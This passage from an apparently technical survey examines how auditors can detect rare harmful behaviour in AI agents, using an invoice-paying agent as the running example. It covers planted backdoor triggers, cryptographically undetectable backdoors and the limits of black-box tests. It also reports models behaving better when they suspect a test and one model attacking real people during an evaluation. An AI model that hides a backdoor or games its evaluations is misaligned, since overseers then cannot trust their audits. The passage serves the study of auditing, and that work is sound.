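invoices. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one harm takes about 18,400 invoices and a thousand harms about 53,000. The same invoices serve for every harm. A longer list does not make rare harms any easier to measure, however.

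The main argument against the criterion is that it misses harms nobody listed. Suppose the agent, in a trigger state, also forwards the supplier's bank details to an outside address. If no reward function counts such messages, they don't affect the comparison, however often they occur. Total variation over the agent's full behaviour would at least include them. The auditor can add broad measures, such as the number of messages sent outside the company, but somebody still has to think of each measure and be able to record it.

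This objection seems decisive when the goal is to find out what an agent might do wrong. It is weaker when the decision concerns a specific loss that the company already measures. Even then, many quite different policies can have nearly equal returns, so policies with the same average loss can carry very different risks.

### When equal averages are not enough

*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions. In the real environment, action a always returns 0, while repeating action b gives a return spread evenly between −2 and 2. In a simplified model, both actions always return 0. Every policy has an expected return of 0 in both the environment and the model, so the model is proper value equivalent.

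A planner who cares about risk needs more than this. One common measure of risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 5%, action b has a CVaR of −1.9 in the real environment and 0 in the model. A cautious planner should choose a, but would have no reason to prefer it when relying on the model.

Kastner and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal choices only for measures that depend solely on the expected return. For other measures, they construct cases where planning in the model leads to suboptimal choices from every starting state, and the shortfall can grow with the planner's aversion to risk.

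The same problem arises when comparing an agent with a proxy. Suppose a wrong payment by the invoice agent costs €1 million, and a different proxy wastes €100 on every invoice. Both lose an average of €10,000 per day. The proxy loses that amount every day, while the agent loses nothing on about 99% of days and at least €1 million on the others. Over the worst 1% of days, the average loss is €10,000 for the proxy and €1 million for the agent. A company with €500,000 in reserve could absorb the proxy's daily loss but not a single wrong payment by the agent.

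As a remedy, Kastner and colleagues define distribution equivalence, which requires the model to match the environment's whole distribution of returns for every policy considered. If it holds for all policies, a policy that is optimal in the model for any risk measure is also optimal in the environment for that measure. Matching whole distributions is impractical, so they also propose matching chosen statistics, such as the mean and the variance. This is enough for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of those statistics plus a constant.

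They tested the practical version in three small environments, using models that matched the return's first two moments (its mean and mean square). Policies planned in these models did better over the worst half of outcomes than policies planned in proper value-equivalent models. In a simulation of option trading, adding such a model also improved an existing risk-sensitive algorithm at CVaR levels below about 80%.

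An auditor can handle some risks without comparing whole distributions. For example, the chance that a day's loss exceeds €500,000 is the expected value of a function that equals 1 on such days and 0 on others. If the state includes the day's running total, the auditor can add this function to the list of rewards. Its value would be about 0.01 for the agent and 0 for the wasteful proxy, which is enough to tell them apart. But the auditor has to choose the limit in advance, as with any other harm.

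### Predicting an agent from purchasing records

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, tested whether a simple model built from logs can predict how well an agent will do purchasing work. They used a multinational company's records, which cover 251,734 purchases from order to payment and contain almost 1.6 million events and 42 kinds of action. Each of the model's 668 states combines the latest event with the type of item, how the company verifies the invoice, the amount of money, and whether a person or a system acted.

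Pal and Bhattacharya split the cases by date and built a Markov model from the earlier 80%. A simulated agent then worked through the remaining 50,347 cases. In each state, a rule passed the decision to a person if the state had fewer than 50 earlier examples, the sums involved were large, or the next action was too uncertain. Otherwise, the agent chose the action that had most often come next in the earlier cases. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, in bits, and varied the limit on it. An action counted as correct if it matched the one in the record.

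The model predicted the agent's accuracy on a step from the share of earlier cases that were followed by the most common action. Across entropy limits from 1 to 3 bits, predicted and actual accuracy on the steps the agent handled itself differed by 3.4 percentage points on average and 4.0 at most. At 2 bits, the model predicted 67.5% and the agent achieved 63.7%.

| Entropy limit | Step accuracy, predicted | Step accuracy, actual | Safe completion, predicted | Safe completion, actual | Completed without a person | Decisions by a person per case |
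|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 72.1% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 67.5% | 63.7% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 65.4% | 61.5% | 35.4% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

Safe completion means that, at every step of a case, the agent either chose the recorded action or passed the decision to a person. The second-to-last column gives the share of cases in which the agent chose the recorded action at every step without help.

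At 2 bits, the same model overestimated step accuracy by 3.8 points and underestimated safe completion of whole cases by 9.2 points. Pal and Bhattacharya attribute the second error to the model's assumption that successes at different steps are independent, whereas a case that stays on a routine path tends to succeed at successive steps. An auditor who checked only step accuracy would not have known the size or direction of the error in safe completion.

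The evidence for using such a model as a proxy is also weaker than the small gap suggests. The simulated agent follows the model's own most likely actions, so the test mainly shows that purchasing practice stayed similar between the earlier and later cases. It does not show that the model could predict a language-model agent with its own policy. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that the records also can't show what would have happened after a different action. If employees had regularly made the same mistake, the agent would have scored well by repeating it.

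The rule for rare states would matter most for the invoice agent. If one invoice in 10,000 were a trigger, the agent would have to process about 500,000 invoices, nearly 14 years of work, before a trigger state had 50 examples. Until then, the rule would send every trigger to a person, but only if the auditor's description of the state distinguished triggers from ordinary invoices. Otherwise, the agent would handle triggers like any other invoice.

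## Agents that differ from the proxy only in rare states

A trigger can be rare by accident or by design. Suppose the invoice agent misreads credit notes that run onto a second page, and few suppliers send them. Accidental failures like this usually occur on similar inputs too, so an auditor who finds one such document can vary it to find more. A trigger is rare by design if somebody planted it, or if the agent behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Such a trigger may be absent from the places where auditors look.

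It also matters whether the trigger stays rare once the agent is in use.

| | Rare in the audit and in use | Rare in the audit, common in use |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | A two-page credit note | A large supplier changes its bank details after the audit |
| By design | A planted signal that a fraudster uses once a year | An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test |

When one invoice in 10,000 is a trigger, the agent in the worked example loses 0.01 units a day. If a supplier that sends a tenth of all invoices changes its bank details and all its invoices become triggers, the agent loses 10 units a day with the same policy.

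### The cost of seeing one trigger

Let ε be the frequency of triggers in the audit distribution. As in the earlier calculation for clean tests, m independent invoices contain no trigger with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this probability at or below η, the auditor needs

m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/η) / ε.

For ε = 0.0001, a 95% chance of seeing a trigger (η = 0.05) takes about 30,000 invoices, and a 99% chance takes about 46,000. Raising the chance from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the sample by only 2.3, but a trigger that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many invoices.

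The auditor must also recognize the trigger when it appears. The proxy helps because it pays a different account from the agent, so comparing the two flags the invoice. But if the audit uses invented suppliers whose bank details never change, ε may be zero, in which case no sample is large enough to include the trigger.

### When triggers are rarer in the audit than in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies an agent with a hidden switch. The inputs that turn the switch on make up a share ε of the audit distribution and a larger share δ of the deployment distribution. When the switch is off, the agent's outputs are identical to a safe agent's. When it is on, the average loss differs by L. The auditor draws m independent inputs from the audit distribution, sees only the outputs, and has to estimate the expected loss in deployment.

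Whatever method the auditor chooses, its average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe agent or the unsafe one. The reason is simple. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ the sample contains no trigger, and the two agents then produce the same log. The auditor has to give the same estimate for both, although their true losses are δL apart. The best compromise is the midpoint, which is wrong by δL/2 either way, so the constant could even be twice as large as the one Srivastava proves.

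The table applies the formula to the invoice agent, with L = 1 and ε = 0.0001.

| Invoices audited | Least error if triggers stay at 1 in 10,000 | Least error if triggers rise to 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0024 units a day | 2.4 units a day |
| 3,000 | 0.0019 units a day | 1.9 units a day |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 units a day | 0.12 units a day |

If triggers stay rare, the possible error is small in absolute terms because the loss is small. The errors in the second column are more worrying, because triggers can become common after testing. Srivastava gives two everyday examples that involve no malice. A self-driving car is tested on few snowy roads and then sold to somebody in a snowy region, and a language model is tested on few abusive messages and then used by people who write many.

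Even an auditor who finds the trigger may not be able to estimate the loss in use, because the estimate also requires δ. In the proof there are only two possible agents, so finding one trigger is enough to identify which one the auditor has. A real auditor who sees one misdirected payment in 10,000 still doesn't know how many suppliers will change banks next year.

The invoice agent fits the theorem's assumptions exactly, but they are less realistic for a language model. Training that changes one behaviour usually changes others slightly, and Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. But that test needs a record of the model from before the change, and it shows only that something changed, not which inputs are dangerous. Srivastava also points out that the bounds are worst-case, so they do not imply that typical trained models contain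 such a switch.

### When the auditor chooses the inputs

Testers who look for failures rarely sample at random. They try something, look at the answer and decide what to try next. For auditors of this kind, Srivastava proves a lower bound of

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

In the proof, each possible input is independently a trigger with probability ε. Earlier answers therefore give no information about which other inputs are triggers, so every new input has the same chance ε of being one, however the auditor picks it.

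The formula no longer contains the share δ. Triggers placed at random are, on average, as rare in use as in the audit, so this construction cannot make them common in use. For the invoice agent and 1,000 chosen invoices, the bound is about 0.002 units a day, less than a quarter of the agent's true loss. This result is much weaker than the one for random samples, and it leaves open whether a resourceful auditor could find a trigger that will be common in use.

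A lottery is also a poor model of accidents. Under a lottery, the agent would pay one invoice correctly and misdirect a nearly identical one, with no pattern across the failures. Practical methods for finding planted triggers rely on patterns, such as a cluster in the model's internal activity or a strong reaction to small changes in the input. Srivastava's construction assumes these patterns don't exist.

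Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but hidden from a resourceful auditor. The construction assumes that certain functions are practically impossible to invert without their secret key, that whoever supplies the inputs in use holds such a key, and that the tester cannot run the function, even in the easy direction. Under these assumptions, there are agents for which every input in use is a trigger, yet no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish them from a safe agent noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect.

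These cryptographic results apply to a company that gets its agent from a source it can't trust, but they have little bearing on a company that trained its own agent and worries that it misreads credit notes.

### What access to the agent's internals adds

An auditor with white-box access may have a probe, a classifier that reads the agent's internal activity and reports whether the switch is on. Let α₀ be the share of ordinary inputs that the probe reports correctly, α₁ the share of triggers that it reports correctly, and γₚ = α₀ + α₁ − 1 its quality, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. If the probe flags a share q of the inputs in use, the estimated share of triggers is

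p = (q − (1 − α₀)) / γₚ.

Srivastava's theorem on probes gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate the expected loss in use within a margin r, with probability 1 − η:

18 ln(12/η) / (γₚ² r²),

from the audit distribution and the same number from the deployment distribution. The frequency of triggers does not appear, and Srivastava concludes that probing bypasses the barrier for black-box tests. For a probe that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.2 million samples from each distribution.

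However, the theorem assumes samples from actual use, which the black-box auditor did not have. An auditor who has them and can score the loss on each could average the losses instead of using a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, this would take about 18,400 samples. A probe is more useful when losses are discovered late, for example when an unpaid supplier complains weeks afterwards.

The proof also has a gap. To estimate the average loss on a trigger, Srivastava corrects the average loss on flagged inputs for the probe's mistakes, but the correction leaves out the share of inputs the probe flags. With the 95% probe and the invoice agent, the corrected estimate of the loss on a trigger is about 0.002 instead of 1. Including that share fixes the formula, but the formula then divides by the frequency of triggers in the sample, so the estimate again needs a large sample when triggers are rare.

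The assumption I would expect to fail first in practice is that the auditor knows the probe's accuracy.

If the probe is right on 94.9% of ordinary invoices instead of 95%, the estimated share of triggers rises by 0.0011, eleven times the true share. Measuring α₁ requires examples of the trigger, which the audit lacks.

A probe can still be useful as an alarm. If triggers rose from 0.01% to 10% of invoices, the share that this probe flags would rise from 5% to 14%, and a company would notice that increase within days.

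### Many policies with the same return

The invoice agent has one known alternative, the proxy. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) study how many queries an auditor needs to identify which policy from a list of M is running, when all of them earn nearly the best possible return. Each query reveals a lot, because the auditor can name any state and receive the agent's exact action probabilities there.

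Their main theorem assumes that in any one state, at most b of the M policies act differently from the rest. If every policy is equally likely, an auditor with n queries identifies the right one with probability at most

(nb + 1) / M.

The n queries can expose at most nb policies. If the agent's policy is not among those, the auditor has to guess among the M − nb that remain. The total chance of success is therefore at most

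nb/M + ((M − nb)/M) × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M.

In the hidden-branch example, a random first step leads into one of M long branches. Policy i departs from the common behaviour only on branch i. Every step gives the same reward whatever the agent does, so all M policies are optimal and the auditor cannot tell them apart by their returns. Here b = 1, and the chance of success after n queries is at most (n + 1)/M. To be right 90% of the time, the auditor needs 14 queries for 16 branches and 921 for 1,024.

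This is only proportional to M. The word "exponentially" in the title means exponential in the number of bits needed to name a policy. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 policies, and twenty can distinguish over a million.

Suppose the invoice agent's trigger is one of 10,000 equally common kinds of invoice. An auditor who tests each kind at most once needs 9,499 queries for a 95% chance of identifying the trigger. With invoices drawn at random, the auditor would need about 30,000 for the same chance of seeing it. Choosing the inputs therefore reduces the number of queries by about two thirds, provided the auditor can list all the kinds.

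The theorem's measure of success fits the invoice example less well. An auditor succeeds by naming an occupancy measure whose total variation distance from the agent's is at most 1/H, where H = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the tolerance is 0.01. The proxy's occupancy measure is 0.0001 away, so an auditor could name it without asking anything and still succeed. Shihab and colleagues avoid this by setting H to 16 times the number of branches. For 10,000 branches, the discount factor would be about 0.999994.

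Assuming equal returns is realistic for behaviour that nobody rewards or penalizes, such as sending a copy of each invoice to an outside address. It is less realistic for a wrong payment, which lowers the return, although a loss of one unit in 10,000 invoices is easy to overlook.

Random behaviour makes the search longer. Suppose each query returns one sampled action, and the action probabilities differ slightly from normal in one of M candidate states. Detecting that such a state exists takes on the order of M/β samples, where β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the normal action distribution to the altered one. If the agent holds 54% of invoices from one of 1,024 suppliers and 50% from each of the others, the paper's scale for this bound is 640,000 samples. Its more conservative estimate for a practical scan is about 22 million.

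Shihab and colleagues also applied this formula to trained policies that steer a simulated ant through a maze. With 160 candidate places, the formula gives a scale of 8,000 samples if the action shifts by a fifth of its normal random variation, and 320 if the shift is as large as that variation. They describe these figures as translations of the theorem, not as proof that such environments are hard to audit.

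### When the search is short

Auditing can be easy even when many policies are equally good. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest paths from one corner to the opposite corner, and an agent may follow any of them. An auditor can identify the path in 14 queries by asking which action the agent takes in the first square, moving to the square that action leads to, and asking again. The first answer alone eliminates half of the paths. The theorem's condition fails here because many policies differ in the same state.

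The same would hold for an invoice agent that departs from its proxy above some unknown amount. An auditor who knows that the threshold is below about €1 million can find it to the nearest euro with 20 queries by halving the range each time. Many accidental faults probably have this kind of structure, so it makes sense to test extreme amounts, long documents and unusual currencies before testing another thousand ordinary invoices.

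Shihab and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in listing the candidate policies, not in choosing among them. Their hidden-branch example counts against this, because the auditor there has the complete list and still needs about M queries.

Their remedy is a trusted reference policy, which must itself be optimal. The developer trains the agent to maximize

V^π − λ · TV(d^π, d⁰),

where d⁰ is the reference's occupancy measure and V^π is on a scale from 0 to 1. Any policy within α of the best achievable score is then at most α/λ away from the reference. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest paths and α = 0.01, a penalty of λ = 0.02 leaves 16 acceptable paths, and λ = 0.1 leaves only the reference path.

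An auditor can't do this afterwards, because it changes how the agent is trained. It is also weak against rare triggers. With α = 0.01, λ has to exceed 100 to exclude a policy that differs from the reference on one invoice in 10,000, so the penalty could be a hundred times the whole range of returns. The developer would also have to measure the distance from the reference during training, and would get zero from a sample without triggers.

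### Why better models cost more to check

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies a different quantity, calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Here ε is the model's error rate, and K limits how quickly the gap can change as the confidence changes. With m labelled examples drawn at random, the smallest calibration error that anyone can reliably measure is on the order of

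(Kε/m)^(1/3).

As a model improves, this floor falls more slowly than the error rate. If the error rate drops a thousandfold, the floor drops only tenfold. To measure a calibration error as small as the error rate ε, the auditor needs on the order of K/ε² examples. At an error rate of one in 10,000 and K = 1, that is 100 million examples, or about 2,700 years of invoices.

Merely detecting a calibration error of that size takes far fewer examples, around 1/ε, which is 10,000 here and on the same scale as the number needed to see one trigger. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test can also measure the error with on the order of 1/ε examples. In Wang's experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, active testing with 2,000 questions brought the error of the estimate below 0.01 for all three models.

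The result does not apply directly to rare triggers. An invoice agent is perfectly calibrated if it states 99.99% confidence on every payment and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account. The result also assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, which has no equivalent for a trigger because a trigger may occur at any confidence level.

Wang extends the argument to agents that work in several steps. If each of ten steps can double a difference in its input, checking the whole chain can take 1,024 times as much work as checking one step. This is a worst case, because a step may also shrink a difference, as when the agent looks up a supplier's misspelled name and corrects it. For steps whose output can jump after a small change in input, such as a call to a tool, the formula gives no finite number.

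Wang and Srivastava seem to disagree about white-box access, but in both, it helps only an auditor who already knows how the model's internals relate to the behaviour in question. Wang proves that reading a model's weights does not lower the floor unless doing so narrows the possible calibration errors to a family with a few unknown parameters. Srivastava finds a large benefit, but assumes a probe of known accuracy.

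### Agents that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one of them, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

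In the worst case, the absence of a test triggers bad behavior, so the agent behaves well throughout the audit and badly in use, with ε close to 0 and δ close to 1. This requires the agent to suspect a test more often in the audit than in use, and to act differently when it does. The 96% figure does not establish either condition.

If the agent is as suspicious in deployment as in the audit, its suspicion does not separate the two distributions. If it suspects a test in only 4% of deployment cases, the total variation distance between audit and deployment is at least 0.92, counting the agent's suspicion as part of the state. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. They argue that if the mix of tasks is the same in the audit and in deployment, suspicion caused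 by the tasks should arise about equally in both, and the audit still represents deployment reasonably well.

Researchers compared recordings of their own staff using a coding agent with simulated versions of the same tasks. The best model they tested correctly picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models did recognize simulations that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, since real users rarely assign such work. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling simulations from real use.

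Even an agent that behaves well only under suspicion would be unsuspecting in 4% of the test cases. If it misbehaved in all of those, about 75 test cases would give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave. If it misbehaved in only one unsuspecting case in 10,000, the auditor would need about 750,000 test cases for the same chance. In this example, suspicion multiplies the number of cases needed to find a trigger by 25. The multiplier is larger if the agent also has suspicions it does not write down.

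The evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six behaved less safely in the evaluations than in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

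In a small experiment on a newer model, however, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, and in only 7% when the prompt included a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour (peralice, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, but if they hold up, an audit that looks like a benchmark could understate Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts by a factor of about five.

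An agent's suspicion can also be wrong. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In these replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

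An auditor therefore needs to measure how much the behaviour changes, as well as how often the agent is suspicious. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

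### What a trigger does to each criterion

The table shows the true value of each measure for the invoice agent and its proxy at two trigger frequencies, and the value an auditor would estimate from a log without triggers. The last two rows are marked to show whether the measure starts from an ordinary invoice or takes the largest value over all states.

| Measure | Triggers at 1 in 10,000 | Triggers at 1 in 10 | Estimate without a trigger |
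|---|---|---|---|
| Action-agreement rate | 99.99% | 90% | 100% |
| Total variation, one invoice | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, agent to proxy | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |
| Average bisimulation distance | 0.01 | 10 | 0 |
| Difference in expected return, ordinary invoice | 0.0099 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Bisimulation distance, largest | 1.0099 | 10.9 | 0 |

A rare trigger barely changes the averages. With a 1% tolerance on the action-agreement rate, an audit would still accept this agent if triggers were a hundred times more common. The averages also depend on the distribution used to compute them. When triggers go from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the disagreement rate, the total variation and the difference in return all grow a thousandfold, and a certificate based on the audit distribution would not reveal the increase.

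The divergence and the largest bisimulation distance reflect even the rarest trigger, but an auditor cannot show that either is small from a sample of ordinary invoices, however large, because a single unseen state could make it large. To bound them, the auditor needs a complete list of states, a proof that covers every input to a small enough network, or a justified assumption that similar invoices lead to similar payments.

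To test agreement under intervention, the auditor creates the test states instead of waiting for them to occur. One edit exposes the trigger if it changes the right detail, but if 10,000 edits are equally plausible, the search is as long as the search through 10,000 kinds of invoice.

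## Estimating and bounding rare disagreement

With random sampling, an auditor needs about 30,000 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing one trigger. Other methods can require far fewer because they use additional information, such as how close the agent came to a different action, how its weaker predecessors failed, or its weights. Much of this information can be misleading if the agent diverges by design. Most of these methods also come from studies of a single model's failures or returns, and only the formal comparison of two networks directly measures how far one model differs from another.

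### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling draws more inputs from regions where the auditor expects failures, then corrects for the skewed sample. If an input x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the auditor's, a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. The average over all sampled inputs is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate as long as q gives some probability to every input on which the agent can fail.

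Suppose that 1% of invoices come from suppliers with new bank details, and the auditor draws half of a 3,000-invoice sample from this group. If all triggers belong to the group, they make up 1% of it, so the sample should contain about 15. To correct for the oversampling, each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, which gives an estimated rate of 15 × 0.02/3,000 = 0.0001, the true rate. A random sample of the same size would contain no triggers 74% of the time, so oversampling the group would probably change the verdict from a pass to a fail. But if all triggers are outside the group, the chance of finding none rises to 86%.

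In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether an algorithm can find a good q by itself. They ran language models with one, two or four layers on short random inputs, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each kind of input, they picked 256 tokens that the model would rank first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each method only about 65,000 runs to estimate them.

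Their importance sampling methods use gradients to estimate how much replacing one input token would raise the target token's score. The method that adjusts each input token's probability separately worked better on the smaller models. The method that changes one token at a time can find tokens that matter only in combination, and it worked better on the larger models.

Importance sampling needs to find an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which can estimate the output's probability without finding one. Their main version records the model's final internal state on random inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. 65,000 recorded states give over four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.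 In the invoice agent, one part might respond to new bank details and the other to a second page. If each feature appears on one invoice in 100, about one combination in 10,000 has both, even if no sampled invoice had both.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these tests, but a planted trigger can defeat both methods. If the agent reacts only to an exact code, near matches may not affect its scores, in which case gradients won't lead to the code. If the code produces an internal state unlike any that ordinary invoices produce, recombining ordinary states won't reproduce it.

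Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives the right probability that an input has it. If a trigger were hidden this way, the estimated probability would be correct and tiny, but it wouldn't protect against a fraudster who knows the trigger. To detect an agent that behaves well only in training, they suggest a wider input distribution that gives some probability to anything the agent could meet in use.

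### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Let s(x) be the agent's score for the best wrong account minus its score for the right one, so that the agent pays wrongly when s(x) is above 0. The auditor sets rising levels L₁ < L₂ < L₃ < 0 and uses

P(s > 0) = P(s > L₁) · P(s > L₂ | s > L₁) · P(s > L₃ | s > L₂) · P(s > 0 | s > L₃).

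At each level, an algorithm discards the cases below it, copies those above it and varies the copies at random. If one case in ten passes each of four levels, the estimated rate is the product of those fractions, 0.0001. With 1,000 independent cases per level, the estimate would have a standard error of about 19% of the true rate. By contrast, a random sample of 4,000 invoices would contain no trigger 67% of the time.

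Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's test. They vary the model's final internal state instead of its text, and fit a distribution to recorded states to keep the variations realistic. Some of the states they reach may still not correspond to any possible text.

They also changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss,

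q/p − ln(q/p) − 1,

where q is now the true probability and p the estimate. This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, which happens often with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor can't do that, because the true probability is what the audit is trying to find. Parulekar and Liu instead use

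∫ (t − q)(t + c)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant c keeps the loss finite at zero, and α determines how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. If c is negligible, α = 1.5 penalizes tenfold errors in either direction equally, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. For a trigger rate of 0.0001, the Itakura–Saito loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

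The ranking of methods depends on α. With α = 1.5, splitting beat the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombining states on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombining did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. An auditor deciding on a release has reason to prefer the method that overestimates. Estimates for the rarest cases are also hard to score. At a probability of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, so the measured rate used as the true value has a standard error of about 48%.

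Splitting would change the verdict on the invoice agent if the agent became more inclined to choose a wrong account as invoices became more unusual. With a planted trigger, the score may stay flat until the trigger appears, leaving no intermediate levels for splitting to use. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

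A language model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and use a result from extreme value theory. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is roughly a straight line in ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in an evaluation and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

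Suppose the invoice agent chooses accounts at random, and the auditor can read its probability of paying a wrong account on each of 1,000 invoices. One invoice in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, the exponent shrinks by a third whenever the number of invoices grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 invoices should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The auditor could therefore forecast the risk of a mistake even though a log of the agent's payments would probably show none.

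Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of a fixed harmful answer, which takes less compute than sampling many answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their broader tests of the riskiest query, with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

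The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the highest scores seen so far can be extrapolated to the rare failures that matter. Both assumptions can fail for an agent with a planted trigger. In the worked example, the chance of a wrong payment jumps from 0 to 1 at a trigger, so a month without triggers provides nothing to extrapolate from, and the agent would still pass.

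### Learning from weaker agents

A proxy that fails more often than the agent can be more useful for finding rare failures than one that closely matches the agent. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied simulated humanoids that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training runs, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more runs than the agent was trained on.

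Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues used the training records to fit a network f(x) that predicts the chance of failure from the starting position x. They then drew many starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest prediction, and repeated this until it fell. This took a median of 33 runs. For a simulated racing car, the median was 5, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Based on the median ratio for each task, random testing took 3,100 times as many runs as this search for the humanoid and 198 times as many for the car.

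The prediction f can be useful even if its absolute values are wrong. If the earlier versions failed 100 times as often but from the same positions, f would be 100 times too high everywhere and still rank the positions correctly. To estimate a failure rate, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling, choosing each starting position x with probability proportional to √f(x) times its normal frequency. A poor f makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as f is positive wherever the agent can fail.

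If an earlier invoice agent misdirected one payment in 100, including every payment the current agent would misdirect, a month's log would contain about 30 examples. The auditor could then test the current agent on the invoices most similar to those and would probably find a trigger quickly.

This depends on old and new versions failing in related ways. If somebody planted the trigger in the last round of training, no earlier version would react to it, so the search would concentrate on invoices the current agent handles correctly.

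### Choosing which runs to add to a log

An auditor often has a log from another system, such as the proxy, a previous version or human employees, and can afford only a few new runs. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, choose those runs to fill gaps in the log. Let d(s, a) be the agent's occupancy measure and q(s, a) that of the log and new runs combined. Their method looks for a policy for the new runs that minimizes

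Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a).

The sum is 1 if the two occupancy measures are equal, and infinite if the agent visits a state-action pair that the combined data never cover. After each round of new runs, the algorithm updates its estimates of the environment and of both occupancy measures. Finally, it weights the recorded rewards by d/q to estimate the agent's expected return.

The table gives the mean squared error of that estimate in two simulated tasks. The grid task started with a log of 100 runs and the spacecraft task with 1,000.

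| Task | New runs | Log only | New runs with random or partly random actions | New runs with the agent itself | Designed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
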